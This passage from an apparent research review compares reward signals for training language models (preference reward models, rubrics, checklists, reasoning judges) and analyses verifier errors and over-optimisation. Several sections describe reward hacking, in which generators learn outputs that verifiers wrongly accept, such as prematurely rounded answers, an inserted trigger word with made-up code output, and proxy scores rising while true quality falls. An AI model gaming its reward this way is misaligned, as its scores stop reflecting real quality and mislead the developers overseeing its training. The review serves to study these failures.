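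The reference checks did best on every benchmark in the table and added only 0.7% to the time per training step, compared with 8.3% for the preference reward model and 6.1% for the rubric judge. But they used reference answers written by GPT-4o-mini, which the preference reward model had no access to. Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 of these references gave the larger generator an average of 36.3, only a point below reinforcement learning with the preference reward model. Some of the reference checks' lead may therefore come from what the references contain.

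Rubrics can have the same advantage. Gunjal and colleagues give a reference answer to the model that writes their rubrics. That model sorts the criteria into essential facts or safety checks, important reasoning, optional extras and common pitfalls. The resulting rubric contains some of the reference's information. If training with the rubric produces a better generator than training with a preference reward model, the reason could be this extra information rather than the rubric format.

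### The same feedback as choices or as criteria

A fairer test would give both scorers the same human feedback. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used an Nvidia dataset in which people wrote comments on two responses to each prompt. A language model extracted principles, such as clarity or accuracy of information, from these comments and recorded whether each response satisfied them. The researchers kept a principle only if every annotator who commented on a response had raised something similar. This reduced 1.2 million extracted principles to about 33,000 distinct judgements.

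They then trained a judge to output "yes" or "no" for whether a response satisfies a given principle. The reward is the log-odds of "yes", so a 90% chance of "yes" gives 2.2 and a 50% chance gives 0. For comparison, they trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on preferences between the same responses.

Each scorer was used to train Qwen3-32B with GRPO. On a newer version of Arena-Hard, Qwen3-32B scored 44.0 before training, 47.5 after training with the Bradley-Terry model and 55.6 after training with the principle judge. On WildBench, another chat benchmark, the scores were 67.6, 67.4 and 70.3. Training with the principle judge, a verifier whose criteria came from people, clearly gave better results than training with the preference reward model. But the principle judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, while the Bradley-Terry model produced a score immediately, so the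 gain could come from the reasoning, the principles or both.

Wang and colleagues also compared scorers that don't reason. Their figures show how often each scorer picked the better response in two standard tests, which didn't involve a generator.

| Scorer without reasoning | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Yes/no model trained on one fixed principle | 79.9% | 71.4% |
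| Model trained on many principles, always asked about accuracy | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Model trained on many principles, asked about the most relevant one | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Training on verdicts about single responses instead of choices between pairs raised scores by 1.4 and 2.5 points. Training on many principles raised scores further only on RM-Bench, except when the researchers also chose a suitable principle for each category of question. The choice of principle therefore seems to matter at least as much as the switch from pairs to single responses.

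In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) kept the preference labels fixed and varied whether the judge used rubrics. They trained two judges from the same 5,000 preference pairs, and both reasoned before choosing a response. One judge also received a rubric from a separate model, which had learned from those pairs which rubrics led to correct choices. That judge was trained to reject misleading rubrics.

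Each judge then labelled pairs for DPO. For Tulu3-8B-SFT, a model with only supervised post-training, the AlpacaEval score rose from 12.8 to 19.0 without rubrics and to 25.0 with them. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 37.4 to 38.2 without rubrics and to 40.9 with them. Rubrics can therefore help even when all the underlying labels are choices between two responses.

Bad rubrics made a Qwen3-8B judge less accurate than it was with no rubric. On a set of hard comparisons, the judge chose correctly 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly by how well they separated the correct response from the other, so a "good" rubric was to some extent one that pointed to the right answer.

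### Checklists tested against exact rules

In most of these experiments, a language model also scored the final results. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, avoided this by training on instructions whose constraints a program can check exactly, such as length limits or forbidden words. During training, they gave the generator no access to the program and used a language model's verdicts to reward the generator instead. They then measured the outcome with IFEval, which uses the same 25 kinds of constraint.

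This study had no preference reward model, but it compared judges with and without a checklist. The generator, Cohere's Command R7B, scored 73.9% on IFEval before training. Training with a 20-billion-parameter judge raised the score to 84.2% when the judge answered one checklist item at a time, and to 80.8% when it gave a single verdict on the whole response. With a 120-billion-parameter judge, the single verdict led to a higher score than the checklist, 85.6% compared with 85.0%. Training directly on the exact rules gave 88.9%.

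Dash and colleagues explain the result as a trade-off between noise and bias. A single yes/no verdict has a variance of at most 0.25. Averaging K verdicts with independent errors lowers that maximum to 1/(4K), or 0.05 for a five-item checklist. But averaging also introduces bias, because it gives partial credit to a response that misses something essential. A checklist should therefore help most when single verdicts are unreliable, as they were with the smaller judge.

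The generator's score also depends on the quality of the checklists. After 200 training steps with the smaller judge, it scored 75.1% with checklists written by its own untrained version, 82.4% with checklists written by DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% with the true list of constraints. Open-ended requests have no such list, so these results are probably close to the best case for the method.

### Judges that reason about correctness

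*RLLM* (Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues) tested judges on maths problems for which exact-answer rules are unreliable, for instance because the answer is a complicated expression. The researchers trained an already post-trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 such problems with several rewards. None of the scorers in this table was given reference answers.

| Reward | Size of scorer | Average on five maths competitions |
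|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 35.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 8B | 36.0 |
| Prompted Llama 3.1 | 8B | 35.7 |
| Prompted Qwen3 | 1.7B | 38.8 |
| Prompted Qwen3 | 32B | 41.9 |
| Qwen3 trained as a judge | 32B | 43.4 |

The largest difference, between 36.0 and 43.4, is not a fair comparison of verifiers with preferences, because the trained judge was four times the size of the preference reward model and had learned from a 120-billion-parameter model's verdicts on the generator's own answers. The two 8-billion-parameter scorers, both derived from Llama 3.1, are much better matched, and their results were almost the same. A Qwen3 judge no larger than the generator did better than either. The scorer's ability to reason about maths seems to matter more here than whether its labels were preferences or verdicts.

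When reference answers were available, an exact-answer rule gave 35.7 on these problems and a trained judge gave 43.2. The researchers chose these problems because rules can't check them reliably, so the rule's failure is unsurprising. The gap was smaller on problems that rules can check, where the rule gave 39.6 and the judge 40.9. A reasoning judge is probably worth using only where a simple rule fails.

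For chat, Whitehouse and colleagues used the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model as the judge. It read two responses together and scored each from 0 to 10. Training with this judge raised the generator's AlpacaEval score from 37.5 to 43.9, compared with 43.0 when Skywork-Reward-V2 supplied the reward. Because the judge compared responses and scored them without stated criteria, this method resembles training on an AI's preferences more than training on a verifier.

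### Using both rewards in one run

A developer can combine the two signals, most simply by using an answer checker on maths prompts and a preference reward model on chat prompts. Yin and colleagues tried this with 2,500 prompts of each kind, dividing the preference scores by 20 to bring them closer to the checker's scale. They also ran the two kinds of training one after the other, with 5,000 prompts in each stage.

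| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model on maths and chat | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Checker on maths, preference reward model on chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Checker on maths first, then preference reward model on chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Preference reward model on chat first, then checker on maths | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

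In the mixed runs, the checker appeared to improve maths and weaken conversation, but nearly all of its advantage in maths disappeared when the first configuration was run again with a different random seed. That second run scored 80.6 on MATH500 and 14.4 on AIME. It scored 52.5 on AlpacaEval, so the loss in conversation seems more likely to be real. Starting with the checker and finishing with preferences gave the best maths results, but the sequential runs had twice as much training as the mixed ones. DeepSeek-AI followed a similar order in the final stage for R1, adding the preference reward only near the end.

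Jiang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on a mix of rewards, with 10,000 prompts in each run. Each prompt had only one kind of reward, so GRPO's standardisation reduced the effect of the rewards' different scales.

| Prompts and rewards | Maths average | Open-ended average |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| Maths with an answer checker | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| Half maths with a checker, half open-ended with a preference reward model | 50.4 | 28.2 |
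| Half maths with a checker, half open-ended with reference checks | 51.9 | 30.7 |
| Open-ended with reference checks | 49.8 | 31.1 |

Replacing half of the maths prompts with open-ended ones and reference checks did not lower the maths average and added 8 points on open-ended tasks. The preference reward model also combined well with the checker, with an open-ended average of 28.2, close to the 28.8 it reached with 10,000 open-ended prompts and no maths. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites a similar finding that combining answer checks on closed problems with rubric scores on open questions worked better than using either signal alone.

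### Who supplied the labels and who scored the results

None of these experiments had people and a rubric judge label the same pairs and then trained identical generators on the two sets of labels. In an earlier study, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared a language model's preferences with people's and found that generators trained on either were similarly good. But both the model and the people chose between two responses. The result therefore supports replacing human annotators with a model, but leaves open whether verdicts on criteria are better training labels than choices.

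The newer studies also don't clearly separate human labels from AI labels. The experiments by Yin, Jiang and Whitehouse and their colleagues all use the Skywork-Reward-V2 model to represent preferences. Liu and colleagues built that model's training data from a small set of human-checked pairs and a lot of automatic filtering, and the model's good results in maths may be partly due to the annotators' checks of facts and code. The 5,000 pairs that Kawabata and Sugawara used come from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback.

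Each signal also tends to do better on benchmarks that resemble it. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to judge which of two responses is better, and a preference reward model is trained to predict almost the same thing. InFoBench and FollowBench count the requirements that a response meets, much like a checklist. The gains may still be real, but how much they matter to users depends on which kind of test is closer to what users want.

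To see how much their result depended on the judge, Yin and colleagues had a second language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, score three of their generators again. Training on chat prompts with the preference reward model still beat training on maths with the checker, but its lead fell from 31.3 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. The lead remained when the researchers corrected for response length and formatting on Arena-Hard, so those don't explain it. A bias that both judges share could still contribute, and Kohli's finding that models from different companies make similar mistakes is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

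### Results by type of task

For questions with short, checkable answers, an exact-answer rule is still the natural choice. It takes little compute, and no preference reward model in these experiments clearly beat one on maths where the rule worked. Training without the rule reduces performance surprisingly little, at least for small base models. If the rule can't recognise correct answers reliably, a judge that reasons well is the better replacement.

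The evidence for checklists is strongest on requests with several explicit requirements. Programs scored some of those results, so an AI judge's preferences can't explain all the gains. The method needs a competent judge and a checklist that names the right requirements, which are easier to identify when the user has stated them.

In open conversation, preference reward models have a large advantage over answer checkers, but the evidence on rubrics is mixed. A preference reward model did better than rubrics in the experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues, while a rubric judge nearly matched one in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. The principle judge of Wang and colleagues outperformed a preference reward model by 8 points, helped by reasoning that the reward model lacked. A much fairer comparison would use a preference reward model that reasons before scoring and is trained on the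 same human feedback.

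## How accurate a verifier has to be

Every verifier makes mistakes. High error rates sometimes do little harm in training, while a small but consistent error can ruin it.

### Random errors

Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts, and b the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, a right answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong answer earns a. The expected gap between them is

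(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b.

Statisticians call this Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

Suppose that the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers (a = 0.1) and rejects 20% of right ones (b = 0.2), and that the generator is right 10% of the time. Out of 100 answers, 10 are right and the verifier accepts 8 of them. It also accepts 9 of the 90 wrong ones. Only 8 of the 17 rewarded answers, or 47%, are right.

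The gap in average reward between right and wrong answers is still 0.7. The average reward over all answers is 0.17, so right answers get 0.63 more than that on average and wrong ones get 0.07 less. Training makes the 9 accepted wrong answers more likely, but it makes the other 81 less likely, and the average update is still in the right direction. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.376 here and 0.3 with a perfect verifier. The difference in average advantage between right and wrong answers is therefore 1.86 instead of 3.33, so the verifier's errors remove nearly half of the signal.

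Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a theory of GRPO training on this gap, J. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero, and noise affects only how long this takes. If J is negative, the share grows until wrong answers dominate. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python while adding different amounts of noise to the verifier. The model's accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The theory assumes that the generator sometimes gets the answer right before training, since training can't reinforce an answer that never appears.

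In this theory, false negatives slow the end of training more than false positives do. If the verifier accepts every right answer, the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t², where t is training time. With some false negatives, it falls only as 1/t. Late in training, nearly all answers are right. Without false negatives, nearly all rewards are then equal, and GRPO greatly magnifies the penalty on a rare wrong answer. Random rejections of right answers keep the rewards varied, which removes this magnification.

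### Experiments with random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems, each with three unit tests. With a chosen probability, they inverted all the test results for a group of answers, so that code that passed a test appeared to fail it and vice versa. They then measured the average score on 90 other problems, using the true test results.

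The score was 89.0% without noise. It stayed within 1 point of this at noise rates up to 20%, was 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. Each estimate comes from a few runs. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Inverting a group's results reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If a fraction p of groups is inverted, the average update is (1 − 2p) times the clean one, the same factor as for randomly flipped preferences. Other noise at the same rate did more harm. The final score was 88.3% with 10% of groups inverted, 86.3% with 10% of individual answers inverted, and 85.2% with 10% of individual test results inverted. The latter two kinds of error can change the ranking of answers within a group. But the 86.3% and 85.2% scores come from only two runs each, so the size of the difference is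 uncertain.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether extra computation can make up for noise in the reward, as it should if noise only slows learning. In its experiments, two small Qwen2.5 models trained on school maths with random errors in the reward, and the number of answers per prompt varied. More answers brought sharply diminishing returns and didn't close the accuracy gap between noisy and clean rewards. False negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives did, which fits the theory's account of late training. Because the runs were of limited length, the remaining gap doesn't disprove a theory about where training eventually ends, but it still matters to developers, whose compute is also limited.

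A developer who knows a and b can correct for them by replacing each reward r with (r − a)/(1 − a − b), which makes the expected reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the earlier example, an accepted answer would earn 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates how often rewards flip and adjusts for it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections and reports that both improve on uncorrected training. It estimates the false-negative rate by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule rejected.

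With GRPO, however, the simple correction changes nothing if a and b are the same for all answers, because GRPO already removes the level and scale of the rewards. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes Cai and colleagues' method as effectively a change in the learning rate.

### Wrong reference answers

A checker can work perfectly and still give wrong rewards if the stored answer is wrong. Some earlier studies suggested that such errors hardly matter. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) cites one study reporting that a model trained entirely on incorrect answers to maths problems came within 5% of a model trained on correct answers.

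Zhu and Kang rechecked that study's data with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic maths checker and a judge model, and inspected samples by hand. At least 16% of the answers labelled incorrect were correct. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9% lower than after training on correct answers, and about the same as after training with a reward for putting any answer in a box. When 50% of the answers were wrong, five modified algorithms, including one of Cai and colleagues' corrections, did about as well as ordinary GRPO, and accuracy was more than 3% lower than after training on clean data.

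Human-labelled data has the same problem. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

The formula for random errors helps explain why wrong references are so harmful. If the stored answer to a question is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer, so b is 1 for that question. It also accepts any wrong answer that matches the stored one, so the gap is 1 − a − 1 = −a. Training on that question can only push the generator the wrong way, and it does so every time the question appears. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye instead drew new errors each time in their experiments, so a question that gave a misleading signal once usually gave a correct one the next time. The average gap across a dataset can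 be positive even when the gap is negative on many of its questions.

### Errors that depend on the answer

The derivation also treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose again that the verifier accepts 9 of 90 wrong answers and 8 of 10 right ones, but that the 9 are now exactly the ones that round too early, which the verifier accepts because they are close to the correct number. The error rates are still 0.1 and 0.2, but rounding too early now earns the highest average reward, at 1.0, compared with 0.8 for a right answer and 0 for any other wrong answer.

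The table shows what would happen if, in each round, the generator learned to reproduce exactly the mix of answers the verifier had just accepted.

| Rounds of training | Random errors: right | Random errors: accepted | Early rounding: right | Early rounding: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 17% | 10% | 17% |
| 1 | 47% | 43% | 47% | 91% |
| 2 | 88% | 71% | 42% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 79% | 36% | 93% |
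| 10 | 100% | 80% | 11% | 98% |

After one round, both generators are right 47% of the time. Accuracy then keeps rising with random errors, but not with early rounding, where it falls while the acceptance rate continues to climb. In the early-rounding case, the same verifier now accepts every wrong answer the generator still writes, so the false-positive rate has risen from 0.1 to 1 and the gap has gone from 0.7 to −0.2. If the verifier accepted all right answers, right and rounded answers would be rewarded equally, and accuracy would stay at 53%.

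Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using both an accurate verifier and verifiers with deliberate errors. With the accurate verifier, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Random errors slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy. When the verifier instead accepted any answer close enough to the correct one, accuracy levelled off too early, because by about step 50 the verifier was accepting nearly every answer.

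Another verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off. When it was "python", they wrote code, made up its output and ended with almost no correct answers. The researchers attribute the difference to whether answers containing the word were better or worse than average to begin with.

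The initial error rate did not predict which outcome would occur. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number started with fewer false positives than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it were worse. A very high false-negative rate did little lasting damage. One verifier rejected all answers in English, which at first meant almost every correct answer, but the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

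Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition for this kind of failure, assuming that the verifier accepts all right answers. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let s(R), s(W) and s(N) be the directions of change in the generator's parameters that most increase the log-probability of right answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers. Then q grows exactly when

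(s(W) − s(R)) · (s(R) − s(N)) + q × |s(W) − s(R)|² > 0.

The product of the two differences is positive when training the model to prefer right answers over rejected ones also makes it favour wrong answers that the verifier accepts over right ones. The squared term is never negative, and it grows as accepted wrong answers become more common.

Researchers have proved that a developer can't tell from the prompts, answers and verdicts recorded in training whether a model is learning to give wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The record would look the same if every accepted answer were right, so the developer needs another source of information about correctness. In one experiment, a small Qwen model had to replace digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. The prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning. After training,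 the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were right. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training updates, 95.2% were right.

Real judges make errors of this kind too. In the programming study, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye also replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the generator's best score was 87.1%, compared with 90.0% using the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the generator's score peaked at 70.4%, then fell to 65.2% while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect ones.

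### Cheap verifiers for rubrics

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, studied real verifiers on questions with no exact answer. They used medical rubrics from the HealthBench benchmark and legal and financial rubrics from PRBench. They tested how well 52 language models judged whether answers met the rubric criteria, and chose 12 as training verifiers. They then trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, each on one verifier's scores.

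Three reference judges that took no part in training, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored the trained generators. Any two of them agreed on 84% to 91% of a sample of 454 criteria, so the judges are not a perfect standard either.

The table shows results for the harder medical questions with seven of the verifiers. F1 combines precision, the share of a verifier's "met" verdicts that the reference judges agreed with, and recall, the share of the judges' "met" verdicts that the verifier also gave. The gap 1 − a − b is approximate and was calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. The last three columns give the scores of generators with 8, 4 and 1.7 billion parameters.

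| Training verifier | F1 | 1 − a − b | 8B | 4B | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
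| None (before training) | – | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Agreement with the reference judges helps identify very weak verifiers. LFM2 24B agreed with them barely more often than chance, and training with it made the two smaller generators worse. The smallest ended up writing answers about one token long.

Among better verifiers, agreement with the reference judges was a poor predictor of how good the trained generator would be. Grok 4.20 agreed with the judges less than GPT oss 20B did, but training with it produced a better generator. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had almost the same agreement, yet training with Gemma doubled the 8-billion-parameter generator's score, while training with Qwen3 halved it. In the Qwen3 run, the verifier was judging answers from a generator that had started as the same model. Self-judging can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 8B also harmed the two smaller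 generators. The researchers did not find the cause.

Agreement predicts so little partly because GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt. If a verifier wrongly marks a criterion as met for all eight answers, its agreement falls, but the mistake cancels out when GRPO subtracts the average. A mistake about only one of the eight changes the advantages. F1 counts both mistakes equally and ignores the weights of the criteria. The researchers also measured F1 on a fixed set of answers from before training.

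Gemma 4 26B gave the best balance of cost and quality. It captured 95% of the best verifier's improvement in each comparison, averaged over the three fields, two sets of questions and three reference judges. Its estimated grading cost was 1.2% of the reference judges' cost. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost about $0.45 with Gemma, compared with $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because Gemma's price per token was lower. An even cheaper verifier captured 82% of the improvement on average, but only 46% on the full set of medical questions.

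These results support trying cheap verifiers, but they don't rule out that an expensive one would work better. The researchers never trained a generator with a reference judge, and they singled out Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results. They also didn't run controlled repeats with different random seeds, so some small differences between verifiers may be due to chance.

### Silent negative transfer

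A verifier that has worked for training a generator on one task can fail on another. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) used models that answer questions about images. The generator wrote four answers to each question, and a Gemini model scored them without seeing the correct answer. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a DPO pair.

Training on verifier rankings worked well on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems. On MMMU, which covers many college subjects, accuracy improved on the questions used for training but fell on new ones. Lin calls this silent negative transfer, because a developer who checked only the training questions would not notice it. The MMMU results are averages over three generators and two verifiers.

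| Task and source of the pairs | Change on training questions | Change on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista, verifier | +9.6 points | +8.0 points |
| MMMU, verifier | +3.5 points | −1.4 points |
| MMMU, correct answers known | +6.7 points | +0.8 points |
| MMMU, verifier with filtering | +5.9 points | +1.0 points |

Lin's explanation treats each update as a direction. Gradient fidelity, F, is the cosine of the angle between the update from the verifier's pairs and the update from correctly ordered pairs on the same questions. It is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they oppose each other. Gradient transferability, T, is the cosine of the angle between the update from correctly ordered pairs on the training questions and the update from correctly ordered pairs on new questions.

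Training needs both to be high enough. A small step is certain to help on new questions, as measured by the DPO objective, if the two angles add up to less than 90°:

arccos F + arccos T < 90°.

On MathVista, F was 0.76 and T was 0.78, which correspond to angles of about 40° and 39°. The verifier's update is therefore at most 79° from the ideal one, so it still helps. For one generator and verifier on MMMU, F was 0.38 and T was 0.31, and the angles add up to 140°. The two deviations can partly cancel, so a sum above 90° doesn't prove harm. But here Lin measured the cosine between the verifier's update and the ideal one directly and found −0.13, which means the update pointed slightly the wrong way.

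Fidelity drops most when the verifier ranks a wrong answer above a right one. At the start of DPO, the update from such a pair is exactly the opposite of the correct one. As the generator learns the correct order, this pair's updates in the wrong direction get stronger.

Lin therefore kept only pairs in which the verifier gave the preferred answer a score of at least 0.9. With one generator, this raised the share of preferred answers that were correct from 41% to 64%. On new MMMU questions, training on the filtered pairs beat training on unfiltered pairs for all six combinations. When Lin instead kept the pairs with the largest difference in score, the preferred answers became slightly less accurate.

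The changes on new MMMU questions are small. The test had 200 questions, so 1.4 points is about three questions, although a separate test on science questions showed the same pattern. Even correctly ordered pairs added less than a point on new questions, so most of the problem was that training on MMMU questions transferred poorly to new ones, which a better verifier would not have fixed.

### Judges close to chance

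For some tasks, no available model may be accurate enough. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether language models can recognise sound research proposals. On average, the models accepted 91.2% of the proposals that experts judged sound, but also 64.8% of those judged unsound. The gap between these rates, 1 − a − b, is only about 0.26. A stricter prompt raised the share of unsound proposals rejected from 35% to 85%. But macro F1, a combined accuracy measure, rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, so the models must also have rejected many more of the sound proposals.

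*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well models choose between proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*) and found that two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it.

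If disagreements with the experts were random errors, training on the best model's choices would keep 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 20% of the signal in the experts' labels, while training on human choices would keep 54%. A judge that agreed with the experts 50% of the time would keep none, and collecting more of its choices would not help. A judge reliably below 50% would train a generator to write worse proposals. With 92 pairs, however, the standard error is about 5 points, so a score slightly below 50% could be chance.

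## What happens when a generator is optimised hard against a verifier

A verifier's error rate is an average over ordinary answers. Picking the highest-scoring answer out of thousands, or training on the scores for hundreds of steps, favours the answers that the verifier overrates most. True quality can then stall or fall while the score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation, and it can happen even if the generator never changes.

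### Choosing from too many answers

Cobbe and colleagues saw over-optimisation in early work on school maths problems, where a 6-billion-parameter verifier picked one solution from a growing number of samples. Accuracy rose up to 400 samples per problem and then began to fall. They suggest that a longer search eventually finds wrong solutions that fool the verifier, and that this outweighs the benefit of more solutions to choose from. Accuracy improved when they chose the final answer by a vote among the top-ranked solutions, which can outvote a single one that fools the verifier. Voting worked best among the top 3 to 5 solutions with 100 samples, and among about the top 30 with 3,200.

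Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the rise and fall as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that correct answers have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.3. With few samples, a correct answer usually wins because its average is higher. With many samples, the spread matters more. The highest of n normally distributed scores lies roughly sqrt(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, so the two best scores are about

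best correct answer = 1 + 1.0 × sqrt(2 log n)

best wrong answer = 0 + 1.3 × sqrt(2 log n).

These are equal when sqrt(2 log n) is 3.33, which gives n = 259. With many more samples than that, the best wrong answer usually scores higher, and accuracy eventually falls towards zero. In general, the crossover is near

n = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

This is only a rough estimate, since it ignores how many of the answers are correct.

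Yano and colleagues checked whether real scores follow this pattern by using six recent reward models, four of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, to score 10,000 stored answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had a wider spread, which is the condition for accuracy to eventually decline. Some of the accuracy curves rose and then fell. Common tests of reward models measure how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one. In this theory, that figure determines whether two samples are better than one, but it is of little use for predicting accuracy with thousands.

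Even if the verifier only accepts or rejects, a larger share of the answers it accepts are wrong when the questions are hard. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. If the generator is right half the time, 2% of accepted answers are wrong, but if it is right 1% of the time, 66% are.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in practice. Human experts rechecked accepted answers and found that they were wrong more often when a prompt had needed more samples before any answer passed. Language models doing the same check underestimated the problem. A developer who samples more to get training pairs for hard prompts will therefore add a growing share of pairs whose "good" answer is wrong.

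### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a generator against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

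They describe the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the starting one. With the starting score set to zero, the true score follows

best-of-N: d × (A − B × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (A − B × log d).

A describes how fast true quality rises at first, and B how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The researchers fitted both constants separately for each method, and they varied with the size of the proxy and its training data. For best-of-N, true quality peaks at d = A/(2B). With the invented values A = 1 and B = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

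| N (approximate) | KL divergence | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The values of N are based on the assumption that the bound on best-of-N's KL divergence is exact, which is nearly true for long answers. That divergence grows with the logarithm of N, so reranking over-optimises slowly as N increases. In this example, drawing about 150 times the optimal number of samples would lose only a quarter of the gain.

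For reinforcement learning, the peak is where log d = A/B − 1. With the same invented constants, the peak would be at d = 20, or a KL divergence of about 400 nats. The fitted constants differ between the two methods, so this comparison only shows that the curve bends down much more slowly with the logarithm.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both reduced over-optimisation, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion parameters, but true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

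Reinforcement learning moved the generator much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N did for the same improvement. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised. On a plot of true scores against proxy scores, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true score.

Random noise in the proxy doesn't explain why true quality eventually falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a proxy score one point higher then raises the true score by half a point on average, so selecting harder never lowers the average true score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training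 data, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Yano and colleagues found that wrong answers' scores are more widely spread, which would also break the assumption of independent noise.

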